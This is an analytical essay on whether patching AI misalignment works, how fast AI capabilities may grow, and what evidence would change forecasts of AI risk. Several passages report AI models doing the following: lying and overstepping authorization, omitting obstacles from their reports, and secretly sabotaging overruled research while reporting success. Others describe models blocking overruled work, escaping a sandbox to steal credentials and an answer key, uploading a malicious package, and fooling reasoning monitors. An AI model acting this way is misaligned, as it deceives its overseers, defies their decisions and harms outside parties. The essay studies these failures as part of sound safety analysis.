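OpenAI had no quick fix for GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that it was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

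In late September OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other whether it reported what it had done.

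OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

So OpenAI improved one kind of behavior, but an aspect of honest reporting got worse, and honest reporting was one of the two areas where the shelved model had fallen short. The instructions in Codex are an easy and useful fix, but they don't change the model's tendency to leave out bad news, so anyone who builds another product on the same model would need to add a similar fix.

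### Removing a cause or suppressing a symptom

A fix for misbehavior may remove its cause, or it may only teach the model not to misbehave in certain situations. OpenAI notes that training against scheming could make a model honest or teach it to hide its dishonesty better, and that the two results look the same from outside.

Good behavior in the situations used for training is only weak evidence that a repair removed the cause of the misbehavior rather than suppressing the symptom. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally likely, and that the model has a 95% chance of behaving well in those situations if the cause is gone and an 85% chance if it is not. Seeing the model behave well then raises the probability that the cause is gone only from 50% to 53%. If the model also behaves well in unfamiliar situations, where the corresponding chances are 80% and 20%, the probability rises to 82%.

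Anthropic's advice examples did well by this standard. They contained no scenarios like the blackmail test, yet training on them nearly eliminated misbehavior on it, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on examples of resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test but not on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call that kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

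A year after the original blackmail study, some of the same researchers looked for new failures. In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent works for a fictional research team that plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent objected, but the team overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced the key data with zeros, so the procedure ran normally but had no effect, and then reported success.

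The five Claude models in this test, all from Opus 4.5 or later, never secretly sabotaged the work in 100 runs, but in 39 of them they blocked or changed it without permission and told the team what they had done. Anthropic's training therefore seems to have carried over to honesty better than to respect for other people's decisions. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

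A repair that has removed the cause of a misbehavior should also survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model different initial training, then put them all through reinforcement learning. The versions that were better aligned at the start were still better aligned than the others at the end. But the reinforcement learning used exercises meant to make models harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the repair. The researchers say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

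Anthropic tested that harder case in another experiment by training an Opus-sized model on 80 exercises that the company knew could reward cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model never launched an unauthorized attack before this training. Afterward, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It still looked well aligned in tests that had no obvious grader to satisfy.

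The most direct evidence would come from inside the model, if researchers could see there that it had no hidden aim instead of inferring this from its behavior. Current methods are far from allowing this. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during one of the real attacks, it found only weak signs that the model was less sure than it claimed that the environment was simulated.

Internal measurements can show whether a model's awareness of being tested affected what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic found such an influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

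The evidence that a repair removed a cause is therefore strongest for blackmail, because the researchers used their explanation of the fault to make a prediction that came true. If the model misbehaved because its safety training contained only conversations, more varied exercises should help. When they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises. Behavior also improved greatly after the sandbox repair, but there is no comparable explanation of that fault.

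### The argument that patching works

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe the way other technologies did, with developers releasing systems, finding faults and correcting them. Nobody designed a safe airliner or steam boiler at the first attempt. On this view, the number of faults in today's models matters less than how quickly developers learn from them, and the repairs since 2025 are encouraging.

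Developers have also learned lessons that apply to more than one fault. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior works better than only showing it good behavior, and Anthropic has used their methods in every main model since Opus 4.5. Developers also add tests after each failure. OpenAI now checks for sycophancy before a release, and Anthropic's tests now include an exercise with no permitted solution. If this continues, a fault should become less likely to reach users a second time.

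Even the case of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports this argument. OpenAI found the problem before release, gave up a product it had planned to sell, and had another model ready within two months. That is a large loss for a company but small compared with the harm a dangerous system could do. Some of these repairs may have taken little effort only because safety researchers had already studied the problems, but this too suggests that the process works.

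Aviation history also shows how patching can go wrong. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air near Italy. Engineers modified the other Comets to address the suspected causes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered its internal pressure until it cracked, which showed that the metal was failing from fatigue. The earlier modifications were sensible but addressed the wrong causes.

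Engineers could still make jet airliners safe, because a crash was impossible to miss and airlines could ground the remaining planes. With AI, a failure might go unnoticed, and people might not be able to shut down the systems still running.

### Faults that nobody notices or can undo

The time it takes to deal with a fault includes the time to notice it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company noticed the flattery in ChatGPT within about two days of the full release, helped by the service's 500 million weekly users. Flattery is also unusually easy to see, because it appears in the answer itself.

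Anthropic took much longer to notice a more serious fault. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic found out in August, while gathering records for METR. Its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents had missed the relevant set.

Anthropic's testing before release also gave no warning that Mythos 5 was capable of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic later found that its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A separate set of monitors, which can block actions while a model works, reliably caught such behavior.

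A list of successful fixes can include only faults that somebody noticed, so it makes faults in general look easier to fix than they are. If alignment is hard because some faults stay hidden, developers could still fix the visible ones easily. We should therefore expect many easy fixes whether or not serious hidden faults exist, so one more should barely change our estimate of how likely hidden faults are.

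Some harm also remains after the model is fixed. In the worst incident Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic could retrain or withdraw Mythos 5, but that would not make the stolen credentials secret again. The damage was limited because the model was only trying to solve its exercise and did not try to hide what it did.

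OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update in a day because it still controlled the model. If outsiders have copied a model, or the model can resist correction, a fix that takes one day and three million tokens helps only if somebody finds the fault before release.

The repairs should therefore lower the estimated difficulty of fixing known faults in models that developers still control, perhaps by a lot. They should do much less to lower the estimated danger from a fault that first appears in a system nobody can withdraw. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had left the company less certain about how its models behave.

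## Would slow and visible growth leave enough time to react?

Slow and visible growth in AI capabilities would leave enough time for measures that take days or months, such as withdrawing a model. It would probably not leave enough for safeguards that take many years to design, unless people started on them before warning signs appeared. So far growth has followed a fairly steady but steep trend, and some of it happens inside companies, where the public cannot see it.

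### Slow growth and visible growth

Growth can be slow without being visible. Suppose a company improves its best model a little every month but releases nothing for two years. Its engineers see gradual progress, while everyone else sees one large jump on the day of the release.

Growth can also be visible but fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Almost everyone would notice such a change, but governments would have at most four years to respond.

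Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how people could use a slower takeoff to test systems slightly below human level and bring in governments, so they would not have to get everything right in advance. But ordinary competition among many companies and states would shape the outcome, and no single body could steer it, which would make the extra time less useful.

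Growth could also be fast and hard to see. *AI 2027* envisions millions of person-years of research between today's systems and superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a new kind of AI, different from language models, might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 30 person-years of work or less, before anyone has used it in a product. The essay calls this belief unusual. Language models have improved through enormous and conspicuous effort, which is some evidence against it, but we can't learn much from their history about a method that nobody has invented.

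### One attempt or many

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow growth would not remove the main difficulty. In their view, before a system becomes able to defeat humanity, developers can test it, find its faults and change its goals. Afterward, a system that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so alignment has to work on the first try. In the supplement to their book, they compare the situation to enslaving dragons. They say it makes little difference how quickly the dragons grow up, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you".

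Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. They see a continuum from agents with no power to agents that could easily take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because nobody could simply switch it off but it could not wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that developers can find and correct problems during that period.

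Their other comparison is with genetic engineering that makes people smarter over many generations. The last generation might be able to defeat everyone who hadn't been modified. But by then people would have lived with many intermediate generations, and could have adjusted the program whenever something went wrong.

In her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), Clara Collier argued that continuous progress gives people more than one try. Harms (2025) replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, defending the first-try claim without assuming a sudden jump. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers detect too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers could use what they already know about spacecraft, but they couldn't learn from a failed attempt. Harms agrees that a long period of practice on weaker AI would help, though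 it would still be practice on an easier problem.

These positions are more compatible than they look, because AI capabilities can grow gradually and still reach a level at which a failure would be fatal. The main question is how well a system's behavior just below the dangerous level predicts its behavior just above it. It should be a good guide to faults such as misreading instructions, which don't depend on whether the system could win a conflict. It could be a poor guide if the system wants power, since trying to seize power makes sense only when the attempt is likely to succeed. Harms thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous systems will closely resemble current ones.

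The Microsoft example is weaker than it seems for a similar reason. Microsoft needs human employees, customers and courts, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. An AI system that could manage without people wouldn't face those restraints, although other AI systems might restrain it. Barnett and colleagues also object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. That is a fair reason to disregard the dragon analogy, but it gives no reason to think that slow growth would be enough.

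Harms points out that the catastrophe in the book's fictional scenario doesn't require rapid self-improvement, and that the developers in it have chances to notice the warning signs. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers would act on such signs. Barnett and colleagues expect them to, as developers have with past technologies. Harms thinks they are already seeing a steady trickle of warning signs, but not ones blatant enough to make most developers change course.

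### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect enough time to react for a different reason. They think society adopts new technology slowly even when the technology itself improves fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed the world. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications, and adopting them, because each happens on its own timescale. In safety-critical work, adoption lags decades behind technical ability because institutions and regulators slow it down.

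Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers need trials on real roads to collect data for the next version of the software. Trials also turn up problems that nobody would have thought to simulate, such as Waymo's driverless cars honking at one another in the middle of the night when they crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling. If AI has to go through many cycles of trial and revision before anyone trusts it with a power station, people will have seen it fail in smaller ways first.

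On this view, governments don't need to know today which catastrophe to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and to address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers are down is better protected against a network attack by an AI system, a human hacker, or a faulty update. Society can strengthen such defenses as evidence arrives.

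The argument that AI is a normal technology does not depend on models being disappointing, so *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls it strange that interest in the original essay surged after the release of GPT-5. A model would take a long time to reach the operating room whether it was brilliant or mediocre.

Slow adoption protects people best from harm by systems that cautious institutions choose to use. It protects them less from criminals, who don't wait for a regulator's approval, or from accidents at AI companies, which use their own models almost immediately. For example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, and this didn't depend on any hospital or bank adopting it first.

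At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* forecasters helped look for strongly held disagreements between the two camps about the next few years. To everyone's surprise, the group found none. That November, the two sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

The joint essay uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade. They disagree about how fast anyone could build it. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI will require a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. The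 *AI 2027* group expects continuous progress that accelerates dramatically when AI fully automates AI research.

Both sides expect similar events over the next few years, so a few calm years would provide little evidence about which side is right. The acceleration itself would best distinguish the two views, but by the time people saw it, they might have little time left to react.

The two sides also agree on several policies. Kapoor and colleagues want independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and governments to hire enough experts to follow developments. Both sides think rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. So even people who doubt rapid gains will happen want early work on making growth visible.

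### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

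AI can write most of the code without making research much faster. If coding takes 20% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 80% + 2% = 82% of the original time, so research goes 1.22 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise the speed only to 1.25 times, because people would still need the other 80% of the time to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

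By the same arithmetic, a long period of modest gains could still be followed by a sudden change, because most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent of the work. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, research would go 20 times as fast, and at 99% it would go 100 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the last few percent include work that AI can't speed up, such as collecting data from the real world.

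In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps researchers design models, generate training data and find errors. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

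These two accounts can both be true. A company can release models more often without its best model improving any faster. AI may also have contributed a great deal to gains that would otherwise have slowed as research got harder. Or AI's effect may have grown in the weeks between the two accounts. The October account rests on measurements, so it deserves more weight than an executive's description of his company's new products. But METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests Google DeepMind's experience may not be typical.

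Even if AI research only doubled in speed from the first clear warning onward, a response that would otherwise have had four years to finish would have two.

### What outsiders cannot see

The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so public releases show growth only after a delay. The same delay hides a larger gap in ability when growth is faster. Suppose a company's internal models are six months ahead of its products. If the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent figures suggest, the internal models can finish tasks about 3.2 times as long as the public ones can. If it doubles every seven months, METR's older estimate, the ratio is about 1.8.

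Some discoveries also stay secret for good reasons. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on December 5, 2026, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

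Publishing the methods could have helped attackers, so secrecy was sensible here. Some people could still see the growth. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States. But independent researchers cannot judge how large an advance it was. The value of visible growth as a warning depends on who sees it and whether they can act.

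### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, looked for a prediction about AI that they disagreed on and could soon check. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance to an AI winning a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

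Only Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden and very fast rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to about 50%, because a win would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on gradual increases in model size. Yudkowsky named other events he thought were likelier in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, but nobody could tell by 2025 whether those would happen.

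Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on small stakes. A gold medal was twice as likely by Yudkowsky's estimate as by Christiano's, and Christiano called this likelihood ratio of 2 one "bit" of credit for Yudkowsky. Without a gold medal, the ratio in Christiano's favor would have been 92% divided by 84%, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit.

Christiano planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% after a gold medal, which requires a likelihood ratio of 2.33. Combined with his overall 8% chance of a gold medal, this implies a chance of about 13% if takeoff would be hard and about 6% if it would not. By the same numbers, four contests without a gold medal should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

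In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five of the six problems, just enough for gold, but not the sixth, which was the hardest. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the human contestants, and no tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and a commenter on Christiano's post noted that he had confirmed the result.

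Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result showed only incremental progress. Evan Chen, the coach of the US team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from a national contest that spring, and AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The new models' main achievement was reliability, because they completed all five proofs without a logical gap in a single submission.

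AI won gold sooner than Christiano expected, but not suddenly. AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, so anyone following the contest could see that AI was getting close to gold. The result is therefore better evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace than that growth comes in jumps. He had written that he would change his view less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. He had also warned that the bet was a poor test of whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had yet invested in AI that proves theorems.

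### How long a response takes

A response to a warning has four stages, and the total time is

reaction time = detection + agreement + building + deployment

People have to notice the danger, agree to act, design and build a safeguard, and put it into use.

Institutions can take a long time to deal with a danger they see coming, as the replacement of vulnerable encryption shows. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that much of the internet would come to depend on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for replacements in December 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum 10* (2022) set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035.

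Researchers used some of that time well, by attacking the proposals. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of review, with an attack that took about an hour to run on a single processor core. SIKE might have become a standard if the process had been rushed.

The finished standards proved useful in December 2026. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect these standards, so both companies decided to switch to them earlier, in the first half of 2027. They could do this only because others had started work on the replacements ten years before.

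Suppose a safeguard against dangerous AI takes as long to design as those standards did, and the clear warning comes when AI can do 20% of jobs. On Davidson's estimate, that leaves at most four years (48 months) to respond. The table compares three ways of preparing.

| Stage | Everything starts at the warning | Design finished beforehand | Design, monitoring and agreement prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
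| Detection | 7 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Agreement | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Building | 92 months | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment | 34 months | 34 months | 34 months |
| Total | 145 months | 53 months | 38 months |
| Compared with 48 months | 97 months late | 5 months late | 10 months to spare |

The seven months for detection is about how long Anthropic took to notice the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The 92 months for building is how long NIST took to get from its invitation to published standards. The 34 months for deployment runs from that publication to the end of the two companies' target period. The figures for agreement and for faster detection are hypothetical.

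If growth were a third as fast, there would be twelve years to respond, and even people who started at the warning would finish only a month late. If AI research doubled the pace of growth, leaving two years, all three responses would be late. Society would then have to begin deploying the safeguard before the warning or rely on something faster.

The example may overstate how long building would take. Nobody was in a great hurry to replace encryption in 2016, and people who feared a disaster within four years would overlap the stages and accept more mistakes. The example may also understate how long deployment would take, since it relies on Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rich companies with expert staff. Using the government's 2035 goal instead would add more than seven years to every column.

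Many safeguards also take much less time to put in place than a new standard. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in about a day, and a company that detects a dangerous model before release can withhold it. For measures like these, most of the reaction time goes to detecting the problem and agreeing on a response. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early to design new institutions, and helping decision-makers understand the likely challenges now, so that they need less time to catch up when they have to decide.

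## How far has each side said that evidence would move it?

The people most worried about AI have said that some good news would greatly reassure them, especially a solution to alignment that experts accept. Skeptics have said that the same news would hardly affect them, since they already think a catastrophe this century is very unlikely. The best figures come from a small 2023 study. Elsewhere, prominent people on both sides have mostly named the kind of evidence that matters to them without saying how much it would change their estimates.

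### A search for evidence that would change minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for concern.

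*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up designed to test that suspicion. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, many of them recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view.

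The study used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that both would accept and say beforehand how they would respond to it. The participants looked for cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

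The risk in question was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. To count, a catastrophe had to drive humanity extinct or keep its population or economy below a very low level for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors recovered.

The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously than expected that spring, soon after the release of GPT-4.

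Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because each group could list the other's main arguments in terms close to the other's own. It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the AI risk study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), and present it as an exploration of the method's limits.

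### The good news that would matter most

A green flag is an event that would sharply lower someone's estimate of the risk, however unlikely the event. The table lists the concerned group's strongest green flags, then one much weaker piece of good news. The concerned group's initial median estimate was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it, according to the concerned | Concerned estimate if it happens | Implied likelihood ratio | Skeptics' estimate if it happens |
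|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 0.06 | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 0.19 | 0.10% |
| A capable language model provably never describes violence | 10% | 8% | 0.26 | 0.10% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 0.30 | 0.09% |
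| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.05% |
| No evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 75% | 22.78% | 0.89 | 0.10% |

In the group's estimates, an alignment solution lowers the risk from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 2% (odds of 1 to 49), which multiplies the odds by about 0.06. That is far stronger evidence than the single successful test in the earlier worked example, which multiplied the odds by 2/3.

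Both groups gave the alignment solution a 5% chance, but only the concerned group would change its view if it happened. Part of the reason may be that a panel of experts chosen by the concerned team would decide whether the problem had been solved, and the skeptics had little trust in such experts. The skeptics also gave less weight to theory in general, and this would be a theoretical solution.

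To be reassuring, the language model that never describes violence would have to resist every attempt to trick it, perform well on other tasks, and come with a sound theoretical argument for why it could not fail. Several concerned participants said the theoretical argument was what mattered to them, because nobody could produce one without understanding language models far better than researchers did in 2023.

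The closest event to a plateau in the study was a collapse in investment, as no question directly covered AI systems ceasing to improve. It was also the only event in the table that would change the median skeptic's estimate much. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, and a long slowdown would make that less likely before 2100. A plateau could therefore halve their estimate of the danger this century mostly by delaying the danger until after 2100.

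The study's questions are less relevant to the other observations that might weaken the case for early preparation. Nobody asked the participants how they would respond if the same alignment methods kept working from one generation of models to the next, or if developers kept finding easy fixes. The concerned group's strongest green flags involve understanding why a system is safe, or the judgment of people who study the problem. These answers don't show how much a long record of good behavior would reassure the group if nobody understood why the system was safe.

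### What a question is worth

A dramatic green flag can be a poor question to wait for if it will probably never happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ranked questions by their value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer. They compare the estimate before the answer, *q*, with the estimate after it, *p*, using a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

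D(*p*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The value of information is the average of this distance over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

value = P(yes) × D(estimate after yes) + P(no) × D(estimate after no)

Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and gives a 20% chance to an event that would lower that estimate to 6%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to about 29.8% to keep the average at 25%. With base-10 logarithms, the distances from 25% to these two new estimates are 0.055 and 0.0025, so the value is 0.2 × 0.055 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.013.

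That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers divided it by the value of a perfect question, one that reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a perfect question is worth 0.244, so the example is worth about 5% of the maximum. The alignment solution would lower the same person's estimate further, to 2%, but it has only a 5% chance of happening, so it is worth about 2% of the maximum.

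Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for the most informative question for each participant. That question was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. Nobody had measured questions about AI this way before, so it is hard to say whether these figures are low for a question about something that may happen 70 years after the answer is known.

Several popular topics scored zero for the median participant in both groups, including faster economic growth in the United States by 2030, AI systems that write scientific review articles and popular apps by themselves, and a law requiring tests before release. Many public arguments about AI may therefore have little to do with why people disagree about the risk.

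### Why the best question closes only 5% of the gap

The question most likely to bring the groups closer was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by the end of 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The study illustrates its effect with a skeptic called Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9%.

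| | Chance of the finding | Risk if evaluators find it | Risk if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

If evaluators find these abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake will widen to about 30 points. If they don't, it will shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the two people's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. That makes the expected gap a little under 22 points, about 5% smaller than before.

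So the gap would most likely narrow because nothing alarming turned up and Yael became somewhat less worried, while Blake hardly moved. Other skeptics would respond more strongly to the finding. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so this possibility adds very little to the average.

The effect is small for good reasons. Events before 2030 can't settle much about the 70 years that follow. A person whose estimate is 0.1% also can't consistently expect to change it much, for the same reason that limited Carlsmith's forecasters. If the answer to one question could bring the two groups together, they would probably disagree less already.

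This kind of evidence can move people on the same side in opposite directions. Some concerned participants said they would be more worried if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself, because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others said they would be less worried, because evaluators would have caught the ability in time for people to respond. One thought the two effects might cancel out.

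The 22 participants were just as divided over explosive economic growth, defined as world output rising at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. Ten thought this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. One argument for the first view is that AI productive enough to cause such growth is powerful enough to be dangerous. An argument for the second is that people must have learned to control it. By conservation of expected evidence, slower growth should reassure the first ten and make the eight slightly more worried.

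### How the prospect of good news can widen a disagreement

Learning the answers to some questions would probably leave the groups further apart. The clearest example is whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers will say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk have halved. The study illustrates this with Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic who puts it at 0.0000001%.

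Riley gave this good news a 20% chance. Claire's estimate would stay the same whether or not it came. Riley's would fall to 15% if it came, halving the gap between their estimates, and rise to about 34% if it did not, widening the gap.

By Riley's forecast, these possibilities balance, and the expected gap stays at 30 points. But Claire gave the news only a 1% chance. The researchers combined the two forecasts into a chance of about 5%, which raises the expected gap to about 33 points. Disagreement widens on average because the skeptic doubts that the good news will arrive, and the concerned person would take it as a bad sign if it didn't.

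Questions about people's opinions were among the most informative in the study, but only when those people were on the respondent's own side. For the median skeptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 1%. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would not affect them at all.

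Giving more weight to changes of mind on your own side can be reasonable rather than tribal. If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. One skeptic said that since the alignment researchers had not convinced him now, he was not sure he should follow them later, and that it would depend on their reasons. Still, if a leading figure on one side publicly changes their mind, it may have almost no effect on the other side.

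Readers of a summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted online argued about the source of this mutual distrust. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and the concerned group gave them more. One reader suggested that this difference follows from the positions themselves, since someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to history, while someone who expects a break needs a theory to explain it.

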